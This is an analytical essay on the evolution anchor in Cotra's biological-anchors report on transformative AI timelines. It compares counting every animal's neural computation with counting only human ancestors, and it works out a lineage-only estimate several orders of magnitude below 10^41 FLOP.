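# Whose brains count in the evolution anchor: human ancestors only, or every animal with a nervous system

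## The evolution anchor and the question of whose brains to count

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative AI would take about as much computation as animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, and it became a standard reference on the subject. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source people deferred to on the timing of transformative AI.

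The usual figure for the evolution anchor is 10^41 arithmetic operations. It is based on a count of nematodes, a phylum of small worms that were never human ancestors. Whether such animals should be included is an open question, and Cotra's wording supports both answers.

### What the anchor is meant to estimate

Transformative AI means AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Daniel Filan about the report, Cotra gave a measurable version, in which economic growth becomes ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like. To make the forecast concrete, Cotra pictured a single trained model, with many copies working across the economy, and asked when someone could afford the computation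 to train it.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. This report measures total computation in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s. A person takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to grow from infancy to peak productivity, so the brain performs about 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP in that time.

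People in this field compare numbers this large by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, the most of any training run in 2019. The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP is eighteen orders of magnitude higher, or a billion billion times as much.

Nobody had trained a transformative model in 2020, so Cotra had no direct way to know how much compute it would take. She used six biological comparisons instead, which she called anchors. The lowest, the lifetime anchor, starts from the 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra raised it by about three orders of magnitude because machines learn less efficiently than children do. Four others start from the speed of the human brain and extrapolate from how training compute grows with model size. Their middle estimates run from about 10^31 to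 10^38 FLOP. The evolution anchor is higher than all of these, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10% in the final forecast.

The evolution anchor is meant to account for something the lifetime anchor leaves out. A baby learns quickly because evolution produced a brain that is good at learning. Cotra told Filan that evolution searched through a great many possible minds before arriving at the baby's way of learning, and that AI developers might have to repeat all of that search. A 2022 summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI likewise describes evolution, on this view, as a very large search algorithm that eventually stumbled on the human brain.

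Turning this idea into a number also requires assuming that human-designed training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra considered this pessimistic because it implies that engineers' cleverness has saved very little computation compared with simulating natural selection from something very primitive, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She doubted that this was the best anchor to use, but worked out what would follow if it were.

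Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, shared the doubt. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, he called the analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can make much faster progress than the trial and error of natural selection. For the same reason, Ahuja and Schmidt treat the figure as a soft upper bound on what developers would need. They also point out two easily overlooked premises: that brain activity is the right measure of what it took to produce human intelligence, and that FLOP are a reasonable measure of brain activity.

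### How the calculation reaches 10^41

Cotra multiplied the length of time since the first neurons by the amount of neural computation going on at any one moment.

To estimate the length of time, Cotra reasoned that virtually all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split off from other complex-celled life. TimeTree, an online database of such splits, dated this to about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. She put the same period at "~1 billion years" a few lines later and at 1.2 billion in the interview with Filan. All three figures come to between 2 × 10^16 and 4 × 10^16 seconds, so the inconsistency makes little difference to a total of about 10^41.

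The second factor is harder to estimate because it requires population figures for the whole animal kingdom. Cotra took these from a blog post on the number of wild animals alive today. Nematodes stand out, with between 10^20 and 10^22 individuals, and she used the middle value of 10^21. She assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, based on *C. elegans*, a common laboratory nematode with about 7,500 synapses (connections between nerve cells). The rule of thumb behind the figure for the human brain is roughly one FLOP per synapse per second, which gives close to 10^4 FLOP/s for *C. elegans*. Together, the world's nematodes then perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP every second.

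Large brains turn out to add a similar amount. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each make 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, just short of the nematode total. But the human population was far smaller for nearly all of the past, whereas the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore let the nematode stand for the whole period:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

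This is a rough figure, and Cotra presented it as one. The range for the nematode population alone could put the answer anywhere from 10^40 to 10^42. She also noted that the 10^25 FLOP/s leaves out other animals with equally small nervous systems. She wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced the report, she described the report's quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

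To reflect the uncertainty, Cotra built a wide probability distribution around the product, with a long tail towards smaller amounts, and left its centre at about 10^41. She could see ways to improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations or cleaner tests of fitness, but she didn't lower the centre to account for them because the calculation might also be too low. It leaves out the cells that came before true neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA could take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She called leaving the centre alone "an easy fudge" to make up for this.

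### Ancestors, or all animals?

Cotra states the hypothesis in terms of the computation performed in "all animal brains" over the course of evolution, but her calculation refers to ancestors. In it, the "average ancestor" performs about as many FLOP/s as a nematode, the "average population size" is 10^21, and "our ancestors" collectively perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Some pages later, she gives the collective rate for "our ancestors" as 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s when arguing that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution.

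All animals and our ancestors are very different groups. A tree with four living species on it is enough to show how they differ:

```
first animals with neurons
 |
 |-- split 1 (over 500 million years ago)
 |     |-- octopus
 |     '-- nematode
 |
 |-- split 2 (much later)
 |     '-- mouse
 |
 '-- human
```

The vertical line on the left is the human line, the succession of populations from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Animals on the side branches are off-lineage, meaning that they belong to populations that had already split from the human line. Today's mice, octopuses and nematodes are off-lineage, and so are their ancestors back to the split where each branch begins.

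Each of these species shares the trunk with humans until its split. The populations that lived between the first neurons and split 2 were ancestors of both mice and people, and those before split 1 were ancestors of all four species. So an early animal can be on the human line even if it looks nothing like a human. Cotra imagined the first animals on that line as tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

A living nematode is a very distant cousin of humans, not an ancestor, however simple its body. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS compares living species to the leaves of a huge tree, with humans as one leaf and our extinct ancestors as leaves that have already fallen. All the living leaves are equally evolved. On this picture, the nematode's lineage has kept evolving separately since its branch split from ours.

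Humans and acorn worms, a group of burrowing sea animals, last had a common ancestor about 570 million years ago, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Gross-looking Worm Gives Clues About Humans' Ability to Breathe and Talk*. Nematodes are more distantly related to humans than acorn worms are, so their branch must have split from the human line even earlier. If the first neurons appeared 600 million years ago, as in Cotra's calculation, nematodes and their forebears have been off the human line for at least 95% of the period she was adding up. These dates are uncertain by tens of millions of years, and an earlier start for neurons would lower the percentage, but the nematodes in the census are not human ancestors on any of these dates.

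Counting the human line also requires a rule for the many animals that died without offspring, since strictly they are nobody's ancestors. Here the ancestral population means every member of the species on the human line at a given time, including those that left no descendants. A fish that died young counts if its species was on the line, but an almost identical fish of another species in the same sea does not.

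Cotra's calculation uses nematodes for both the typical brain size and the population. The brain size fits either reading, since for much of the past, animals on the human line may well have had nervous systems about as small as a worm's. The population figure of 10^21 doesn't fit the ancestors-only reading, because it covers an entire phylum, with a great many species living at the same time, while the human line runs through only one species at any given date.

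Summaries of the report repeat its ambiguity. Karnofsky describes the anchor as the computations of "all animals in history combined". Cotra, speaking to Filan a year after the draft, described it as a sum over "all of our ancestors" since the first neurons, based on how many of them were alive at each point in time. Epoch AI gives both versions on one page. The text gives a figure of about 10^21 "ancestors" alive at any time, while the drawing of the tree of life shades the whole region with neurons, which includes many branches. Ahuja and Schmidt also write of "all animals" in one place and the "average ancestor" in another.

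The blogger Scott Alexander also switches from counting ancestors to counting all animals, from one paragraph to the next. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he introduces the sum as everything that "any of our ancestors" observed, then multiplies by the total number of animals. He uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each, which gives the same product. He also wondered whether the evolution of Australia's marsupials was strictly necessary for the human brain. Marsupials are not human ancestors, so this is a doubt about which animals to count. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he described the anchor as the calculations in all the brains of all animals, though he misremembered the total as 10^45.

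### Three ways of counting

The whole-biosphere tally adds up the neural computation of every animal with a nervous system, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did in an earlier estimate. The lineage-only tally includes only the ancestral populations along the human line. A third method counts a relevant share of each group's computation, multiplying the total by a relevance weight from 0 to 1 for how much of it counts as search toward intelligence.

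One formula covers all three:

total = sum over groups of (relevance weight × animals alive at a time × FLOP/s per animal × seconds)

The tally covers the whole biosphere if every animal has a weight of 1, and only the human lineage if animals on that line have a weight of 1 and all others have 0. Counting a relevant share allows any weight in between, for animals on or off the human line. Cotra's 10^41 includes the world's nematodes at full weight, so her arithmetic is a whole-biosphere tally, even where she writes about ancestors.

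## The case for counting every nervous system

Most of the animals in the whole-biosphere tally belong to lineages that never led to humans. The main reason for counting them is that natural selection has no foresight. A biologist studying the sea life of 500 million years ago could not have told that one small swimming animal, rather than the worms and molluscs around it, would lead to human intelligence. On this view, the tally should include every lineage as a trial, not only the one that led to humans.

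The computation needed to repeat a search includes the computation used on failures. A company that trains a hundred small models with different designs and keeps the best one has used the computation of all hundred. It couldn't have trained only the best one, because it didn't know beforehand which that would be. Counting only human ancestors would then be like reporting the computation used to train the best model as the total for the whole search. Jennifer Lin proposed measuring the full range of brain designs that evolution searched. Ahuja and Schmidt, who summarise her review of the biological anchors, take this to include every design that existed before the human brain did.

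The anchor's use as an upper bound is another reason to count broadly. Including animals that made no difference makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid, whereas leaving out animals that did could put it below the computation actually required. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or lower. Someone who counted fewer animals would get a lower estimate of the computation and have less reason for such confidence.

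This argument supports 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit, but Cotra also used that figure as the middle of a probability distribution. That distribution puts about half of the probability above 10^41 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with treating the figure as an upper limit.

### A count of 10^25 neurons

Eight years before Cotra's report, Shulman and Bostrom asked in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) whether computers would soon be fast enough to evolve human-level AI using genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm generates many variants of a design, scores them and builds the next generation from the best.

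Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than organisms. Counting organisms would have meant counting 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple single-celled life), 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 humans. They chose neurons because scoring usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and to score a brain design for intelligence, a program would plausibly have to simulate the brain as it grows, learns and thinks. Applied to the argument about trials, this means that every animal's life tested a nervous system, which had to run for the test to happen.

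Insects dominate animal biomass on land, so the count starts with them:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons per insect = 10^24 neurons

The 10^5 is the number of neurons in a fruit fly's brain. A honeybee has almost ten times as many and an ant has 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so 10^5 is a deliberately high average. Shulman and Bostrom then raised the total tenfold, to 10^25, to allow for copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Before agriculture, all humans together had fewer than 10^18 neurons, or one ten-millionth of that total.

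A count based on biomass is much lower. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, took the 2 billion tonnes of carbon in the world's animals and assumed that brains make up 1% of it and that each neuron contains a billionth of a gram. Those inputs give 2 × 10^22 neurons, 500 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. At the same mass per neuron, 10^25 neurons would contain 10 billion tonnes of carbon, five times as much as all animals contain. Insect neurons are smaller than this assumes, but the comparison suggests that Shulman and Bostrom did err on the high side.

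### From neurons to FLOP

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how faithful the simulation is. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take a thousand to ten thousand times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. Abstract models that treat groups of neurons as units take a hundred to a thousand times less than the very simple models.

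Shulman and Bostrom imagined running a billion years of evolution in a single year, so the computer would have to work a billion times faster than life:

speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" gives its estimate as 10^31 to 10^44 "FLOPS", a speed in FLOP/s, for a simulation that runs for a year. Cotra's 10^41 is a total number of FLOP. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole simulation would take between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

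The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom doesn't:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

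The lowest speed here is 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published 10^31. Reaching 10^31 would require each neuron to use only a thousandth of a FLOP per second. The paper doesn't include the working for this step, but subtracting the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice would produce the published figure. With the correction, even the version that needs the least compute comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, slightly above Cotra's total.

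The correction also strengthens the paper's conclusion that another century of progress at the existing rate would not be enough to simulate evolution's neurons directly. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been gaining a factor of ten every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring the speed to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which almost exactly matches the published low end but is a thousand times too slow for the corrected 10^34. Shulman and Bostrom did expect engineers to need far less computation, because much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence.

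Cotra's rule of thumb, one FLOP per synapse per second, gives 1,000 FLOP/s for a neuron with a thousand synapses. At that rate, 10^25 neurons come to 3 × 10^44 FLOP, over a thousand times her total. Kurian also allowed 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, but he counted fewer neurons and got about 10^25 operations per second for all animals. This matches the rate for Cotra's nematodes, partly by coincidence, since he counted neurons firing at top speed and she counted synapses in worms. Over 10^16 seconds, that rate gives 10^41 operations, as it does for Cotra, although Kurian's own total is 10^40. So people who agree to count every nervous system can still reach estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude.

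### Why small animals dominate

In Cotra's calculation, the world's nematodes together perform slightly more computation than its people, at 10^25 FLOP/s against 7 × 10^24. One human brain performs as much computation as 10^11 nematodes, but there are more than 10^11 nematodes per person. Before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10^7 people, the human total was under 10^22 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the nematode total. Small animals need little food and space, and there are enough of them to more than make up for their small brains.

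As a result, the total hardly depends on the animals that seem most relevant to intelligence. Leaving out every ape that ever lived would make no visible difference to 10^41. A defender of the tally can accept this, because the trials in a search that need little computation can be so numerous that they make up most of the total, and because the animals on the human line were also small for much of the past.

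### Checks against Earth's energy budget

To leave nothing out, a ceiling on the compute needed to rerun evolution might have to include simulating animals' bodies and surroundings as well as their nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt review an estimate by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in 10^10 people and multiplied by a million for other life and the environment. This comes to 10^60 FLOP. The factor of a million has no stated basis, and one FLOP per second is probably far too little for an atom.

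Earth's energy supply gives a firmer limit. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil, who treated the planet as a computer with a budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information, and this minimum rises with temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, Earth's budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then lowered the figure:

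- by two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- by four to five because real physical systems use much more than the minimum energy;
- by two to three because most of the energy plays no part in evolution;
- by two because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The deductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, so the result could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

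Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that a joule of food in a person yields more computation than an average joule of sunlight falling on Earth, so human efficiency should give an upper bound. Using the whole body's energy consumption, they got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP and a best guess of 2 × 10^37. Using the brain's consumption alone, they got 6 × 10^40 and 9 × 10^37. Both upper bounds are a little below Cotra's 10^41, and both best guesses are more than three orders of magnitude below it.

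These results are hard to reproduce. The accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy used per FLOP. *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) gives the human body's power use as about 100 watts, and Cotra puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, so each FLOP uses 10^-13 joules. Erdil's energy budget for a billion years, 4 × 10^33 joules, would be enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP. That is about two million times the published upper bound, and the written report mentions no deduction that would explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the closeness of these bounds to 10^41 is weak evidence for that figure.

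Comparing rates of energy use is more informative. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts. At 10^-13 joules per FLOP, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would take 10^12 watts, at most 1% of that, so the living world could have supplied it. But 10^25 neurons at the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail would take 10^18 watts, about six times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Animals can't have used that much, so the Hodgkin–Huxley row must measure the computation needed to imitate neurons, which can be far more than the neurons' own processing. Ahuja and Schmidt likewise warn that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so Earth's energy supply doesn't limit what a simulated rerun could require.

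An energy check can rule out impossibly high estimates of natural computation, but it can't show which organisms' computation contributed to human intelligence, since sunlight feeds grass, bacteria, nematodes and apes alike. The lineage-only tally is smaller than the whole-biosphere tally, so it passes every energy check that the larger one passes. Erdil's method also doesn't isolate nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt think it covers all neural activity plus a significant surplus, and they were unsure whether decay or extinction should count as information processing.

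### The biosphere as a parallel computer

*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) goes further and describes all life as "a large, parallel supercomputer", with DNA as the memory and transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, as the processing. It estimates that all organisms hold 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. If cells transcribed every letter at once, at 30 per second, they would perform about 10^39 operations per second.

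The real rate must be far lower. Lloyd and Reilly count every chemical bond that living things make or break, and get 10^33 to 10^35 per second. *Life's Energy and Information* reports 10^35 bits per second, which Gorshkov derived from the rate of photosynthesis by assuming the greatest possible efficiency. For DNA, *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017) gives 2.5 × 10^29 operations per second across the biosphere.

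Landenmark and colleagues count the DNA of every organism, including clones, because each one interacts with its surroundings differently. This is close to the reasoning for counting every nervous system. But they wanted a new measure of biodiversity, and they left open how coordinated the processing is. Animals hold less than 1% of the DNA they count.

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) applied the idea to search. He asked why nobody had evolved useful software from scratch, and concluded that the task needed far more computing power than anyone had. To show how much computation natural evolution had used, he gathered the DNA count, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron-based estimate and a calculation by Mahoney. Mahoney assumed that 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs each copy their DNA about every 10^6 seconds, which comes to 10^48 operations over 3 billion years. Including RNA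 and protein production raises this to about 10^50.

Lloyd and Reilly estimate that life has performed 10^50 to 10^52 chemical operations over its history, and they compare that history to the training data of an AI model. Kurian estimates 10^60 for all life with complex cells, assuming that protein fibres inside cells process information through a quantum effect. Lloyd and Reilly tried to verify his figure and got one eight to ten orders of magnitude lower.

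These authors raise a difficulty for the whole-biosphere tally, although they count different operations and their totals aren't directly comparable with 10^41 FLOP. If every lineage was a trial and an upper bound must include every trial, the argument seems to cover bacteria and plants as well as animals. Shulman and Bostrom reply that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power cells, and that the key insights for AI may lie in the structure of nervous systems. They also cite Baum, who disagreed and argued that some of the relevant progress came earlier, in how genomes are organised.

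Their reply is reasonable, but it is a judgement about relevance. It gives microbes and plants a weight of 0, so a defender of the tally needs a reason to give every nematode a weight of 1. The best available reason is that a nematode's life tests a design for a nervous system, while a bacterium's doesn't.

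## The case for counting only human ancestors, and what the count comes to

The main argument for counting only human ancestors is that selection built the human brain in one succession of populations, so only the computation in those populations went into it. If a nematode's nervous system makes it slightly better at finding food than its neighbours, and it leaves more young, the genes behind the difference can spread through its own species. They don't reach the populations that led to humans, which split from the nematode's forebears more than 500 million years ago.

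The compute used to train an AI model includes every step of its own training run, even the steps that made the model worse, but not the compute other companies used that year on unrelated models, even if they used the same method. On the lineage-only view, nematodes, insects and octopuses are like those other companies' models.

Extinct species support the same conclusion. Most species that ever lived left no descendants, and whatever selection had produced in them disappeared when they died out. A planet with ten times as many of these species would have had far more neural computation, but the human genome could still have turned out the same.

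Limits on the speed of natural selection also apply to one population at a time, so they don't rise when another species has more members. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways to measure the power of evolution's search, including the generations and population sizes available to human evolution, and the speed limits that the physicist David MacKay calculated in 2009. In MacKay's simple model, a population that reproduces without sex can gain about one bit of information per generation, while a sexual population can gain up to roughly the square root of its genome size in bits.

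The argument has weak points. Other species affected human ancestors as food, predators and parasites, and neighbouring species sometimes exchanged genes with them. We also know only in hindsight which population led to humans. But these are reasons to add to the lineage-only tally, so it helps to calculate that tally first.

### Has anyone published this count?

Nobody seems to have published a full tally of this kind. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 collection of criticisms of the evolution anchor doesn't include a recount by human ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom mention generations and population sizes without adding them up. They cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, but it isn't limited to human ancestors.

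Some people have doubted whether the worms belong in the calculation. Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* (2022) objected that Cotra had left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. One commenter replied that if the brains take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. That is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, which the commenter thought was probably enough.

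Divided among 10^21 nematodes, however, it comes to only a few thousand FLOP/s each. Giving every worm the equivalent of a graphics card would raise the estimate by about seven orders of magnitude. The commenter didn't think "the worms matter that much" and preferred one card for each human-sized creature, or about ten billion cards. The commenter was judging which animals need a detailed world and didn't base that judgement on ancestry. Still, the choice of animals can affect the compute needed to simulate the environment as well as the brains.

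### Three meanings of "lineage"

People can mean at least three things by the human lineage:

- a single chain of parents, such as a woman, her mother, her mother's mother and so on, back to the first animals with neurons;
- every individual with descendants alive today;
- the whole ancestral population, including members that left no descendants.

A single chain of ancestors has one brain at a time, if each parent counts only until the next link is born. This gives the smallest total, but it leaves out nearly everyone who contributed. A person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty generations back, the family tree has 2^30 places, or about a billion. A little further back, it has more places than there were people alive, so the same people must fill many of them.

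Family trees therefore overlap quickly. In 1999, the statistician Joseph Chang calculated that in a population of N members that mates at random, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived about log2(N) generations ago, which is 20 generations for a population of a million. About 1.77 times as far back, or 35 generations ago, every individual was either an ancestor of everyone in the present population or an ancestor of no one in it.

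This kind of ancestry is different from the ancestry of a particular piece of DNA. *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, from the website of the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, discusses the common ancestor of human mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. The woman they all got it from lived 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. Tracing both parents in every generation instead leads to a common ancestor who lived within the last few thousand years.

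Real populations don't mate at random, because people tend to choose partners within their own social group, and mountains and oceans keep groups apart. *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) presents two models that include these divisions, and the common ancestors are still recent. *Research on Ancestry* explains this with small-world networks, in which tight clusters have a few random links between them. Even when the links are sparse, the whole network can behave much like a single cluster. In an email included in Zimmer's *More on Common Ancestors* (2004), Olson explained more simply that someone from one village only has to have children occasionally with someone from the next. Zimmer had reported a date of about 2,300 years ago for the common ancestor.

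Anyone on the human line with descendants alive today is an ancestor of every living human, except in the last few thousand years of that line's 600-million-year history. Counting these ancestors instead of the whole population therefore leaves out only the individuals whose descendants died out.

A simple model gives an idea of how many that is. Suppose that a sexual population stays the same size, so that each member has two offspring on average, and that chance alone decides who has more or fewer (a Poisson distribution). Let q be the probability that an individual's line eventually dies out. This happens only if the lines of all its offspring die out, which gives:

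q = e^(−2(1 − q))

The solution is q ≈ 0.2, so about 80% of the population become ancestors of everyone. Leaving out the rest would lower the total by only about a fifth.

The difference is larger for animals that produce huge numbers of young. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the fish that hatch die without breeding. But a larva that dies within days has a very small brain and uses it only briefly, so animals that die early account for a much smaller share of the computation than of the births.

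A stricter definition would count only ancestors whose DNA survives. Matsen and Evans (2008) study the link between being an ancestor and passing on genes in *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* Twenty generations back, a person's family tree has about a million places, but the person's DNA comes from that generation in only about a thousand pieces, so most of those ancestors passed on no DNA to that person.

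But selection depends on the animals that fail as well as those that succeed. Suppose that a share p of a population carries a gene variant that gives its carriers a small reproductive advantage s. In each generation, the share of carriers rises by about:

s × p × (1 − p)

The last term is the share of the population without the variant. If the animals without it left just as many young, s would be 0 and the variant wouldn't spread. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes the same process one generation at a time. Animals perform billions of steps of learning during their lives, and all of it is lost when they die. The population changes because some animals leave more offspring than others.

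A count that excludes animals without descendants therefore leaves out one side of the comparison. For estimating how much computation a search used, the whole ancestral population is the best of the three meanings, though the single chain is still useful as a minimum.

### A tally by stage

Cotra's formula gives a quick first estimate. There may be around a million species of nematode, most of them still undescribed, so 10^21 worms would average 10^15 per species. If human ancestors had been one such species for the whole period, the total would be:

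10^16 seconds × 10^15 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^35 FLOP

This is a millionth of Cotra's figure because it counts one species out of a million.

A better estimate has to account for brains becoming larger and populations becoming smaller. The table below shows this report's own calculation, which divides the 600 million years into five stages and multiplies the duration, brain speed and population of each. Hominins are the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line, plus close extinct relatives, but the calculation counts only one population at a time.

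| Stage | Million years ago | Seconds | FLOP/s per brain | Population | One chain (FLOP) | Whole population (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early worm-like animals | 600 to 520 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 10^4 | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^34 |
| Early vertebrates, up to the first mammals | 520 to 220 | 9.5 × 10^15 | 10^10 | 10^9 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^34 |
| Small mammals | 220 to 65 | 4.9 × 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^8 | 4.9 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^35 |
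| Primates | 65 to 7 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 | 10^6 | 5.4 × 10^28 | 5.4 × 10^34 |
| Hominins | 7 to 0.01 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| Total | | 1.9 × 10^16 | | | 1.7 × 10^29 | 7.7 × 10^35 |

Counting a single chain of parents gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Counting the whole ancestral population gives about 8 × 10^35 FLOP, which is about five orders of magnitude below 10^41.

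The dates are rounded, and specialists disagree about some of them by tens of millions of years, but moving a boundary that far wouldn't change the total by an order of magnitude. Even if neurons appeared 1.2 billion years ago, another 600 million years of worm-like ancestors would add only 1.9 × 10^35 FLOP, increasing the total by about a quarter.

The brain speeds are less certain, but there is some basis for each:

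- **Worm-like animals.** The figure of 10^4 FLOP/s is Cotra's value for a nematode.
- **Early vertebrates.** An adult zebrafish has roughly 10 million neurons. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, its brain performs 10^10 FLOP/s.
- **Small mammals.** Cotra treats a model running at 10^11 FLOP/s as a tenth of the size of a mouse brain, which puts the mouse at about 10^12.
- **Primates.** Marmosets have about 600 million neurons and chimpanzees about 30 billion. At the human rate of roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, this gives 6 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the table uses a value in between.
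- **Hominins.** Early hominins had brains about a third as large as a modern human's, so the average is lower than the modern 10^15.

The modern human figure comes from a report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the figure. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is, more likely than not, enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does.

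The populations are the weakest inputs, because fossils give very little evidence of how many animals were alive. All five are assumptions, chosen to be high so that the calculation doesn't exaggerate the gap with 10^41. There are probably on the order of 10^11 wild mammals alive today, in about 6,000 species. That averages about 2 × 10^7 per species, a fifth of the table's figure for small mammals. Most living primate species other than humans have far fewer than a million members.

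### Which stage dominates

Small mammals account for almost two-thirds of the computation in the population tally, because they had fairly large brains and fairly large populations, and our ancestors were small mammals for 155 million years. Hominins contribute about 14%, and the worm-like animals only 3%. In the whole-biosphere tally, tiny animals can make up most of the total.

The combined speed of all the brains on the human line varies by only a factor of about 50 across the stages. It is 10^19 FLOP/s for both the worm-like animals and the early vertebrates, because the vertebrates' brains are a million times faster but their population is a million times smaller. It rises to 10^20 for small mammals, falls to 3 × 10^19 for primates and reaches 5 × 10^20 for hominins, which account for only about 1% of the time.

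In a single chain of ancestors, with only one animal counted at a time, population size no longer matters and large brains account for most of the total. Hominins contribute about two-thirds, other primates contribute almost all of the rest, and the 535 million years before primates add only 3%.

Changing the population figures can move the result by roughly a factor of ten. The total would fall to 3 × 10^35 if the small mammals numbered 10^7 instead of 10^8, and rise to 5 × 10^36 if they numbered 10^9. The worm-like animals could also contribute more than the table shows. Zoologists have described fewer than 100,000 species of nematode, and if only 10,000 existed, the average population per species would be 10^17 and the worm stage would come to 2.5 × 10^36.

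But no plausible change brings the tally close to 10^41. The small mammals alone would reach it only if one species had 2 × 10^13 members at any given time, about 200 times the number of wild mammals alive today. The worm-like animals would reach it only if a single species had 4 × 10^21 members, several times Cotra's figure for the world's nematodes.

The table stops at the start of agriculture, about 10,000 years ago, when people already had modern brains. The total computation done by human brains has grown very quickly since then. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, seven billion people perform 2 × 10^34 FLOP in a century, a fifth of the table's total for all hominins over seven million years. But the population was much smaller for most of the last 10,000 years, and including the whole period would raise the total by only about a tenth.

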